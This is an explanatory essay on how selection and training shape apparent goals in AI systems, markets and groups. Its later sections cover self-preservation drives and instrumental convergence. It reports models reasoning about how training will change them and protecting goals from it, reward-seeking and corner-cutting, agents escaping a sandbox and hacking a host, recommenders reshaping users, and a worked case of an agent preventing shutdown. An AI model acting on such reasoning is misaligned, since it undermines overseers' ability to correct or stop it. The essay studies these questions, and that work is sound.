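Whether a model is pursuing a goal or repeating a trained habit shows in how it responds to evidence. Many chatbots have verbal mannerisms, which may have earned high scores from the models that graded them in training. A user can explain that one of these mannerisms is irritating, and the chatbot will agree, give a perceptive account of why it doesn't work for that user, and then do it again. If the chatbot were using the mannerism to please the user, this evidence should have stopped it. A model that is pursuing a score uses what it learns from a failed approach to try another.

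If a chatbot keeps using a mannerism despite every sign that it fails to win approval, the mannerism is a habit by the test Dickinson applied to rats. The habit shows that approval once shaped the chatbot, but it is no evidence that the chatbot wants approval.

The changes in the o3 checkpoints were not reflexes in this sense. A fixed habit of using double quotation marks would have appeared equally in both copies, making the gap zero. The user who proposed the distinction accepts this, and suggests that the same model pursues a score flexibly when a situation looks like a graded exercise and otherwise behaves much more like a helpful colleague with some odd habits. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain range of situations, so a model may seek reward more when writing code than when chatting.

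One of the researchers behind the experiment disagreed about everyday use, saying that models quite often cut corners in ordinary programming too. Others thought the important difference might be supervision. Graded exercises tend to be long tasks that the model does alone, whereas a person frequently checks most everyday work, and the worst behaviour often comes after hours without a check. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model the same job with and without a visible score, and varying how long it works alone. The user had informally observed that a model given a number to increase seemed to neglect everything else, but did better when given only a description of what was wanted.

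The line between a reflex and a pursuit may also be a matter of degree. A reflex that responds to more and more features of a situation starts to look like a strategy, as the essay on bags of heuristics suggested about planning. To predict a model's behaviour, we need to know how much evidence that behaviour takes into account. A habit that works only in the training environment will fail harmlessly elsewhere, but a model that can work out what a new grader rewards will keep pursuing its aim in situations its developers never prepared for.

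### Thinking about the next update

A reward-seeker cares about its score, but not about how that score then changes the model. Some models have begun to consider those changes. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that, while reviewing standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3, they noticed it occasionally considered how its actions might shape future models. For example, it reasoned that if it did something wrong now, training could reinforce the action and make similar ones more likely. It did this without being prompted, on tasks that did not mention training. Højmark and Newman call this *update-aware reasoning*.

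In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. The worry is that the same reasoning would work for any goal. A model with a different goal could behave well in training so that training didn't change that goal, then pursue it later. In the terms of the behavioural selection model, it would be a schemer. Højmark and Newman's best guess, from reading many transcripts, is that the habit grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If so, a model that starts by thinking about what its grader will reward may go on to think about how the grade will change it.

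OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and sometimes considered what training might reinforce but carried on regardless. It also sometimes asked the developers to leave its output out of training or to give the attempt a negative reward. This recalls the agent Turner imagined in 2022, which avoids a reward because it foresees the effect on itself. A model that asks for a lower score is not, at that moment, trying to get the highest reward on the episode, even though reward shaped it throughout.

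## Optimised wholes and the goals of their parts

Most of the systems discussed so far, such as a mouse or a network with frozen weights, have an obvious boundary, but a market, a committee or a team of AI models does not. We can ask about the goals of the whole or of any of its parts, and the answers may differ. The whole can reliably produce a result that none of its parts is aiming at. It can also have no goals even when its parts have clear ones.

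### Markets that select profitable firms

Economists usually assume that firms try to maximise their profits. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that a manager cannot use profit maximisation as a rule when results are uncertain, because each plan has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of ruin, a manager may prefer one of them, but neither is *the* profit-maximising choice.

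Alchian looked instead at which firms survive. A firm stays in business if it makes a profit and disappears if it makes losses, whatever the reasons for its decisions. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is dawdling.

Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an observer might take them for shrewd planners. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes, although no traveller has changed course.

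In the same way, an industry can respond to prices that all its members ignore. Suppose half the firms in an industry use eight hours of labour and $10 of machinery to make an item, and the other half use four hours and $50 of machinery. The item sells for $100. At a wage of $10 an hour, both kinds of firm spend $90 per item. If the wage rises to $12, the first kind spends $106 and the second $98. Once the first kind has gone bankrupt, the industry uses four hours of labour per item instead of an average of six, just as if a careful manager had replaced workers with machines. Yet every owner could truthfully tell a survey that higher wages had not changed how the firm worked. For this reason, Alchian thought surveys of businessmen were a bad way to test economic theory.

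He also warned against treating long survival as evidence of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand if the players left the game to their heirs.

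Alchian accepted that firms have goals. He first showed what chance alone could do, then brought purpose back into his account, mainly as trial and error and the imitation of successful firms. Imitation corresponds to heredity in biology, and firms that copy badly sometimes innovate by accident. He concluded that motivation and foresight are sufficient for success but not necessary. The argument is theoretical, so it does not show how many real firms succeed by luck, but it does make a firm's survival poor evidence of what its managers were trying to do.

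### Traders that pick random prices

Markets can also produce good results without driving anyone out of business. In the late 1980s Shyam Sunder taught a course on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University, in which students wrote programs that traded with one another. Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the students wanted to compete against a program by their teacher. He and a colleague, Dan Gode, wrote one whose strategy took up a single line of code.

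The market was a *double auction*, in which buyers make bids, sellers ask for prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Each of the six sellers had a private cost for every unit it could sell, and each of the six buyers had a private value for every unit it could buy. Sunder and Gode's program asked for a random price between its cost and $200 when selling and bid a random price between zero and its value when buying, so it never made an offer that would lose it money. It had no memory, learned nothing and made no attempt to get a good price.

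Economists judge such a market by adding up the gains from all its trades. If a buyer values an item at $90 and it costs the seller $40, trading it creates a gain of $50. The price determines only how they split it. *Allocative efficiency* is the total gain as a percentage of the largest total that any set of trades could have produced.

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared markets made up of these programs with markets of human traders, and with markets of programs that picked prices at random without regard to losses. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009), a survey of the field, reproduces the average efficiency in five markets with different patterns of supply and demand:

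| Market | Random traders, losses allowed | Random traders, no losses | Human traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 97.1% | 90.2% |

The random traders that avoided losses did about as well as people, and clearly better in the fifth market. Gode and Sunder found this so hard to believe that they spent months looking for errors in their software.

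A simplified auction helps to explain the result. Suppose that one seller has an item that costs nothing to supply. One buyer values it at $100, and a great many others value it at a lower amount, V. The largest possible gain is $100, and the market achieves it only if the first buyer gets the item. All the buyers bid at random up to their own values, and the highest bid wins. With so many low-value buyers, one of them will almost certainly bid close to V, so the first buyer loses whenever its own bid is below V. This happens with probability V/100, and the lost gain is then 100 − V:

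expected loss = (V/100) × (100 − V)

If V is $10, the first buyer is rarely outbid and the expected loss is $9. If V is $90, the first buyer is usually outbid, but by someone who values the item nearly as much, so the expected loss is again $9. The expected loss is highest when V is $50, at $25. Average efficiency therefore cannot fall below 75%, even though no buyer weighs its chance of winning against the price.

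According to Sunder, this minimum rises to 81% when sellers also name prices and everyone can keep making new offers. If the auction stopped after one round of offers, the minimum would be 50%, because a random bid is often lower than a random ask. Sunder concludes that the high efficiency of double auctions comes largely from their rules.

Critics have disputed several parts of this conclusion. Gode and Sunder also said that prices in their markets converged towards equilibrium, the price at which supply matches demand. Cliff and Bruten (1997) showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose every seller has a cost of $50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should bring the price down to about $50, but random sellers ask for anything between $50 and $200, so the average price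 has to be higher. Cliff and Bruten gave their own traders a simple way to learn from recent offers, and these traders behaved much more like people.

That is a good objection to the claim about prices, but it does not affect the efficiency result, which depends on who trades and not on what they pay. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, by Gjerstad and Shachat, raises a more relevant problem. Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget constraint imposed by the market. A real market can stop buyers from spending money they do not have, but it cannot stop them from paying more than an item is worth to them, because nobody running the market knows that value. The constraint must therefore belong to the traders, who refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. The results for random traders that could make losses show how badly the market can do without it.

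Gjerstad and Shachat seem to be right that the traders have some self-interest. But a rule against losing money concerns only a trader's own account. No trader in these markets represents the total gain or knows anyone else's costs, so the traders achieve nearly the largest possible total gain without aiming at it.

Other market rules matter too. In the original experiment, traders could keep drawing new random prices, which economists call resampling. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the result but finds that it depends on a previously unnoticed assumption about the market's procedure. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that when traders cannot resample, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient. Learning then greatly improves efficiency, although it slightly reduces efficiency when traders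 can resample.

Traders who pursue profit more cleverly can also harm the market as a whole. The winner of a 1990 tournament for trading programs waited until a bid and an ask were close together, then took the deal. Researchers later let profitable programs become more common, as natural selection would. According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, the winning program did badly once it was in the majority, and market efficiency was low. Presumably too few traders were left to negotiate.

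### Short-sighted learners in an outer loop

Developers sometimes train many AI systems at once and repeatedly replace the worst with copies of the best. This adds a second layer of selection to ordinary training, much as bankruptcy selected among Alchian's firms. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied its possible effects in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

Their main concern is systems that recommend articles and are scored on how accurately they predict what users will click. Such a system can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Suppose that half the users are football fans, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time, and the other half have varied tastes, so it predicts their clicks correctly only 50% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 70%. If its recommendations bore the second group into leaving,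 its accuracy rises to 90%, although it predicts nobody's clicks better than before.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learning method does not respond to it. Developers can try to hide the incentive to change users by training a system only on immediate results, so that it never learns to give up present score for a later benefit. Their experiments test whether the incentive stays hidden when developers add an outer loop of selection.

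In one test, a learner plays a game against its own past self. At each step, it either cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did at the previous step:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by half a point, but it lowers the reward at the next step by a whole point. A learner that always defects therefore gets −0.5 every time, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The policy is a single number turned into a probability, like that of the two-armed bandit in "How selection shapes a system without giving it the selection criterion". REINFORCE adjusts this number using only the reward at the current step, so the learner should come to defect, and without an outer loop it nearly always did.

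The outer loop was *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies from the best-performing fifth and randomly changes the learning rates. With large populations, many learners ended up cooperating. Suppose one learner cooperates nearly every time and another nearly always defects. The first will usually have the higher reward when the outer loop compares them, so the outer loop copies it over the second. REINFORCE keeps moving every learner towards defection, but the copying can more than offset this.

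Learners also cooperated when the outer loop acted after every step, so the longer period over which it otherwise measures results can't be the only cause. Krueger and colleagues explain this by a correlation between a learner's present and past behaviour. A learner that is likely to cooperate now was probably cooperating a moment ago too, so it is already getting the benefit when the outer loop compares rewards. A similar correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. When they used Q-learning, the method behind DQN, and set it to count only immediate reward, the learner still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Training a system on immediate rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave as if only immediate rewards mattered.

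Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner takes its place, and gains no advantage over its rivals. With context swapping, learners cooperated almost as rarely as they did without an outer loop. The main exception was small populations with very frequent selection, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

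They then built a simplified news service with several types of user. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much they liked what it showed them. The recommender was a small network trained to predict clicks. Adding the outer loop improved its accuracy sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Typically, only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. The outer loop increased these changes only among recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate. Context swapping did not work well in this experiment.

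A company that tunes its recommender for engagement could build a similar outer loop without meaning to. Suppose it trains a model only to predict the next click, but every month its staff compare several versions and keep the one whose users spent the most time on the service. A version that makes people fonder of whatever holds their attention will tend to win. After enough rounds, the recommender could steadily change people's tastes, even though the model still predicts only the next click and the staff only wanted to increase time spent on the service.

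The experiment shows that checking each model's training objective is not enough to rule out the problem. It does not show that the problem occurs at any real company. The researchers designed their simulated users to be changed by recommendations, and real staff can look at what they are selecting and decide against it.

A cooperating learner does not necessarily have the goal of improving its own future. If cooperation stopped increasing future reward, a learner with frozen weights would keep cooperating, while a population still under selection would gradually change. The test in *Discovering Agents* is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. By that test, the population together with its outer loop comes closer to pursuing future reward than any single learner does.

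### A committee without consistent preferences

Ann, Ben and Cal are choosing between three holidays, A, B and C, by majority vote. Ann ranks them A, B, C. Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cal ranks them C, A, B. Ann and Cal prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cal prefer C to A. The group therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

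A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options that the chooser prefers. To describe this group, it would have to satisfy

u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A)

which is impossible, because the first two conditions make u(A) greater than u(C). Each of the three friends has a consistent ranking that a utility function can easily describe, but the group does not.

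This makes it hard to say what the group wants. If it votes between A and B first, and then between the winner and C, it will choose C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the holiday. A travel agent could also exploit the group by selling it tickets for A, then charging a small fee to exchange them for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. A majority would approve every exchange, and the group would end up with its original tickets and less money.

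Cycles like this are not rare. If each of three people is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, one in 18 combinations (12 of 216) produces a cycle.

But a group with a cycle can still have some goals. Ann, Ben and Cal may all prefer any of the holidays to staying at home, and the group may then pursue a holiday persistently, finding another flight if the airline cancels the first. If the others agreed to let Ann decide, the group's preferences would also become consistent. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet a few modest conditions and always give a consistent result, unless one person's preferences settle everything.

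### When a group counts as an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. They apply the same standard to groups as to individuals. An agent needs states that represent how things are, states that motivate it to change things, and the ability to act on both. It also has to keep these states reasonably consistent, which is difficult for a group that decides everything by majority vote.

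In a well-known example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but different majorities hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. This is like the Condorcet cycle, except that it concerns beliefs instead of preferences. The court could avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the first two questions and working out the third from the answers. It would then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable.

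This example supports List and Pettit's view that a group's attitudes can differ from those of most of its members. To predict what the court will do, we need to know its procedure, because polling the judges on liability would give the wrong answer. A company can be an agent in this sense if, for example, its board sets targets, its accounts show whether the company is meeting them, and somebody notices when two of its plans conflict.

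The double auction would probably not qualify, because nothing in it represents the total gain or motivates anyone to increase it. An interpretationist might still attribute a goal to the market if assuming that it wants goods to go to whoever values them most predicted its behaviour well, as with Dennett's chess computer. Efficiency could also be a function of double auctions without being a goal. Sunder suggests that double auctions may have evolved in human societies because they benefited the people who used them, which would give them a function much as a history of selection gives a heart its function.

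### A system of AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that advanced AI could be a large collection of services that each carry out certain tasks, rather than the single system with a single goal that writers have often imagined. One service might translate documents and another might design machinery, while others help develop new services. Together they could do whatever a generally intelligent agent could do, but they would not have to form such an agent.

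Part of his argument is that the developers, the training system and the trained agents are distinct, so the reward that updates the agents need not be something they seek (although the late o3 checkpoints showed that it can be). It is even less natural to think of a single creature collecting rewards when agents pool their experience. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars can send its data to a central system, which trains one driver and copies it to every car. A car that has a near miss then learns no more from it than the rest of the fleet does.

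Drexler also argues that optimisation can limit what a system does. If a translation service has to be accurate, quick and cheap, and is penalised for doing anything outside the task, optimising it harder should make it a better translator and less likely to do anything else. Optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, so the developers do not need a system with broad goals to do that either. The argument seems right when the scoring covers what the developers care about. But the recommender in the news experiment also had a narrow task, predicting clicks, and selecting for accuracy still increased its effect on users.

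He then argues that a system of many services need not maximise any utility function, even if each service behaves like a rational agent. The three friends on holiday are a small example. Services may also compete, check one another's work or serve customers who want opposite things. Asking what such a system wants would tell us little, as it would for the economy of France.

Drexler does not conclude that such a system would be safe. He accepts that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and says that researchers need to study how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging. He also expects that a system of services could develop general tendencies, such as acquiring resources, which he compares to tropisms, the growth of plants in a certain direction, such as towards light. Alchian similarly wrote in 1950 that plants grow on the sunny side of a building because leaves that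 happen to get more sun grow faster, not because the plants want to be there. Drexler distinguishes a system with tropisms from an agent with a will, but the two may be similarly dangerous to people in their way.

The simplest way to make an agent out of services is to put them in a planning loop. Suppose a shop has a model that predicts how much profit it would make at any given price. The model only makes predictions, and would predict a loss as readily as a profit. Someone writes a ten-line program that runs the model on a hundred prices, charges the one with the highest predicted profit, records the sales, updates the model and repeats. The program contains no information about shopping, and the model has no preference between prices. Together they pursue profit, and will find a new price if a competitor opens across the road.

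Changing one word in the program, from "highest" to "lowest", would make the same system ruin the shop just as skilfully. Flint calls this retargetability, and it shows that the goal is in the ten lines of the program, while nearly all the competence is in the model. A language model in a program that repeatedly prompts it to plan, act and check the results could work the same way. Tests of a model by itself may therefore reveal little about the goals of a system built from it.

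This reply does not refute Drexler's argument, since he never claimed that services could not form an agent. But it means that to keep the whole system limited, developers have to control how people connect the components as well as limit each one. The section "Whether training for tasks produces drives such as self-preservation" covers Drexler's more recent essay on AI systems and their drives.

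### Groups of language models

Researchers have begun to test whether groups of language models behave in ways that their members do not individually. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired up agents and had each choose a name from a list. Both agents gained points if their names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet populations settled on a shared name. Some populations came to favour particular names even though the agents had no such preference when tested individually. A small group of agents that kept using another name could also change the convention.

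Such a preference belongs to the population in the sense that testing the agents separately would not reveal it. But it is weak evidence of a collective goal. Each agent was trying to match its partner, and the shared name was a by-product, much as an efficient allocation was in Gode and Sunder's market. To show that the population had the goal of keeping its convention, one would want to see it resist or reverse changes to the convention more than the agents' individual attempts to match their partners would explain.

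Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing for a collective goal. Groups of agents had to choose numbers that added up to a hidden target. They could not talk to one another and received minimal feedback about the group's total. With basic instructions, the agents showed little sign of dividing up the work. When Riedl gave each agent a different persona and told it to think about what the others might do, the agents settled into complementary roles that served the group's target.

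These groups showed goal-directed behaviour that depended on how their members fitted together, but the experimenter supplied both the goal and the instruction that made the agents coordinate. The study therefore supports the idea that prompts can make a collection of models more like a single agent, but not that such groups develop goals of their own.

Teams of models also often fail to pursue a goal that someone has given them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of such teams working on programming and other tasks. Members ignored what others told them, withheld information that another member needed, or stopped before anyone had properly checked the result. By List and Pettit's standard, such a team would be a poor candidate for an agent, even if each member was quite capable. The models in these studies are now old, though, and newer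 ones may well coordinate better.

### Choosing the boundary

Because wholes and parts can differ in this way, a claim that a system has a goal is incomplete until it specifies where the system begins and ends. The company with the engagement-tuned recommender could reasonably receive three different answers:

| What counts as the system | What it adjusts to | What it pursues, if anything |
|---|---|---|
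| The model with its weights frozen | The user and the articles available | At most, a correct prediction of the next click |
| The model and the monthly selection by staff | How long users spend on the service | More engagement |
| The whole company | Sales, complaints, the law and its directors' decisions | Profit, or whatever else its directors decide on |

Which boundary to draw depends on the question, but once it is drawn, we can look for evidence of a goal by changing what the system's actions lead to and seeing whether its behaviour changes. If users started to spend less time on the service whenever it showed them angry articles, the frozen model would still recommend those articles to anyone it expected to click on them. The monthly selection would eventually replace it with a version that stopped recommending them.

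How far ahead the prediction looks also matters. Studying the current model is enough to predict what a user will see this afternoon, but predicting what the service will recommend in a year also requires taking the monthly selection into account, because the company may have replaced the model several times by then.

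## Whether training for tasks produces drives such as self-preservation

Animals try to stay alive whatever else they are doing. The worry is that strong training for useful work might give AI systems a similar *drive*, a standing goal that they bring to every task, even though nobody selected them for it. A recommender model's click predictions would be the same whether or not it was going to be deleted tomorrow. It is harder to know what to expect of a system that can work on a project for days, read its operators' emails and discover that they plan to switch it off.

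### Selecting organisms and selecting parameters

Drexler thinks that training for tasks does not produce such drives by default. In *The Resource Frame*, an essay published in November 2025 and revised in January 2026, he blames the expectation that it will on the "creature frame", the habit of picturing any intelligent system as something like an animal. Every intelligence we know of came from evolution, which works on whole organisms. An animal that dies before it can breed passes nothing on, so animals' mental abilities developed because they served survival and reproduction.

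In machine learning, gradient descent keeps changes to a model's parameters (chiefly its weights) that reduce errors on tasks, and researchers keep the network designs, training methods and datasets that produce useful systems. Neither process selects for how long a particular system keeps running. When a model gets an answer wrong, the algorithm adjusts its weights rather than deleting it. People can also store the model, copy it and run it when they need it, so it can continue to exist without acting to preserve itself. Drexler prefers to see AI as a resource, a pool of abilities that people direct and combine, as in the systems of services he described in 2019.

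Drexler accepts that AI systems can become self-preserving in some cases. Language models learn from text by people who wanted to live, and can reproduce that pattern when the context suggests it. Reinforcement learning in an environment can also lead to self-preserving behaviour, though he points out that training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play often. Developers could deliberately build a system that maintains its goals over time, or a company could set an AI to maximise profit, which he considers worse. He calls these risks contingent because they depend on choices people can change, whereas a drive that organised the whole system, as survival does in animals, would be much harder to remove.

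Drexler claims that current methods do not produce basic survival drives by default, and that people can organise highly capable AI so that it remains steerable. He does not rule out goal-directed behaviour in AI systems, nor does he claim that capable systems are automatically safe or that AI development is free of serious risks. He is more worried about systems that are very good at pleasing people, as social media feeds are, than about systems that fight to survive.

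The contrast with evolution holds for gradient descent. But developers also select whole models when they keep one in service and retire another. They usually select for usefulness, not for efforts to stay in service. That could change if a model could influence the decision, like the fitness-seekers that Redwood Research describes.

Drexler also argues that his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, whereas he needs to show only that some designs do not. That is fair in a debate about what is possible, but a forecast depends on what developers build. Training on human text and reinforcement learning, two of his exceptions, are both standard for today's leading models.

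### Domestic animals and wild ones

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition will act on whole AI systems much as natural selection acts on organisms. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds survive and multiply more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AI meets these conditions because AI systems differ, companies copy the successful ones, and new models inherit features from old ones. He thinks natural selection usually favours selfishness, so he expects competition between companies and between countries to favour AIs that deceive people and seek power.

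Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or prevent them from breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it matters little to biological theory, but Boudry and Friederich think it determines whether selection will produce selfishness. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI systems are still domesticated, because developers decide which models to build, release and withdraw.

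A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for killing. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could well come to strive for dominance and resist being switched off if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power over many generations.

Market competition might lead to selfish AI even if no company wants it. Boudry and Friederich reply that aircraft and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets because of customers, regulators and liability laws. They accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and engineers understand little of what happens inside it. But they suggest that control may not require such understanding, since breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

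The comparison with breeding is imperfect because a language model, unlike a dog, can know what it is being selected for. Late checkpoints of o3 changed their behaviour according to what they believed a grader wanted. Boudry and Friederich consider whether a selfish AI would hide its selfishness to avoid being weeded out, and object that this assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. That is a good answer to Hendrycks, who was trying to explain where selfishness would come from. But it does not address the possibility that something that looks like selfishness has another source, and they leave the best-known candidate, instrumental convergence, outside the scope of their paper.

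### Long tasks and obstacles

Soares thinks that difficult work is enough to produce something like wanting. For example, an AI organising a conference might find that the venue has flooded, the main speaker is ill and the caterer has gone bankrupt. If it moves on to some other project after each setback, it will never get the conference organised. To succeed, it has to keep finding new ways to reach the same target, which is all that Soares means by wanting. An AI that is good at getting round obstacles in general might treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle.

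*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) combines this with a claim about what the AI will want. In an interview about the book, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares says that training gives AIs drives for things that were only correlated with good scores. In his view, small differences between such a drive and what the developers wanted would become large once the AI was clever enough to create new options for itself, as people did when they invented junk food.

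Soares gives the example of chatbots that encourage users' delusions. If someone asks a chatbot what to tell a person with symptoms of psychosis, it suggests telling them to get some sleep, not that they are the chosen one. In real conversations, chatbots have sometimes done the opposite. Soares takes this as a sign that they are pursuing something other than helpfulness, perhaps the user's approval. That is plausible, but a trained habit of agreeing with people would produce the same conversations. This is also the kind of harm Drexler expects from systems selected to please.

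Soares is not reassured by chatbots becoming more helpful. As with the coin in CoinRun, an AI that cares about something that merely coincides with helpfulness in training would also become more helpful. He is right, but greater helpfulness is equally consistent with a model that has no standing goals and just follows its prompt.

The argument predicts more wanting as AI systems manage longer tasks, and the length of the tasks they can manage has grown very quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's latest measurements of *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On METR's largely software tasks, the longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on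 a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

These figures make it hard to maintain that AI systems do nothing that resembles wanting. Boudry writes in *What Does AI Want?* that AI systems will sit there until the end of time if nobody asks them anything. But a system partway through a three-day job is not waiting for a question, and it presumably meets many setbacks before it finishes. Some of Boudry's readers cited an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reader called this functional self-preservation, but also attributed it to sheer competence at pursuing a given path. That fits Soares's point about obstacles better than it fits a wish to survive.

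METR's figures do not settle whether a model has wants that last beyond the task. A time horizon of 27 hours measures how long the job would take a person, not how long the model holds on to a goal. METR also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Soares's argument applies most strongly to large projects in an unpredictable world, where models are still weakest.

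### Survival as a means to an end

A system does not have to value its own existence to protect it. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some things are useful for almost any goal, and that staying in operation is one of them. An AI that has been switched off cannot finish organising a conference, prove a theorem or raise money for charity. This is the idea of *instrumental convergence*, and it takes the form of a conditional. A system will try to keep running and gain resources if:

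1. It acts on a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake.
2. The goal extends past the time when someone might switch the system off.
3. Continuing to run, or having more resources, would make the goal more likely.
4. The system recognises this, and nothing else it cares about outweighs it.

A result by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad (2026) discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, shows how the last premise works. An agent knows that somebody may press its shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or press the button itself. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it interferes and 100% if it presses. Suppose also that it values carrying on at 10 and being off at 2. The expected values are:

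leave: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

prevent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

press: 2

So the agent prevents the press, and if we swap the two values, it presses the button itself. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers one outcome to the other will reliably try to influence the button. But he assumes that the agent does not mind tampering with the button. If tampering itself counted as a loss of 5, preventing the press would be worth only 4.2, and the agent would leave the button alone.

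Thorstad compares this with a dog that drops something disgusting when its owner asks. Other things being equal, the dog would rather eat it, but it can also prefer to let go *if asked*. An AI might likewise prefer to keep working but also prefer to stop when told to. He adds that an agent may have many final goals, including respect for what people want, so showing that survival would help with one of them does not show that the agent will pursue survival. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Most people, for example, do not sabotage their colleagues, although most could advance their careers by doing so.

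In 2021, Alex Turner and several colleagues proved that in certain environments, most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down or go on to one of three other outcomes. If we rank the four outcomes at random, shutdown comes first only a quarter of the time. The theorem assumes that goals are picked at random and that agents pursue them perfectly. Training does not pick goals at random, so we can conclude little from the theorem about trained networks until we know which goals they tend to learn.

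In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because we often cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. For someone on an island, whether a boat or a well gives more power depends on whether they want to leave or stay. Tarsney thinks the idea is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal.

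The participants in this dispute mostly accept the conditional and disagree about its premises:

| Premise | Who doubts it | How Soares's argument answers |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts on a final goal | Drexler, who thinks that current training produces systems that respond to requests | Hard tasks require steering towards a target, whatever one calls it |
| The goal extends past a possible shutdown | Boudry, who thinks that programmed goals are narrow and tied to a context | Long projects need a target that survives many setbacks |
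| Survival or resources would help | Tarsney, in part, since what counts as power can depend on the goal | An AI that is switched off can no longer steer towards anything |
| Nothing else the system cares about outweighs this | Thorstad, who thinks that other goals may conflict with survival | Developers have little ability to choose what an AI cares about |

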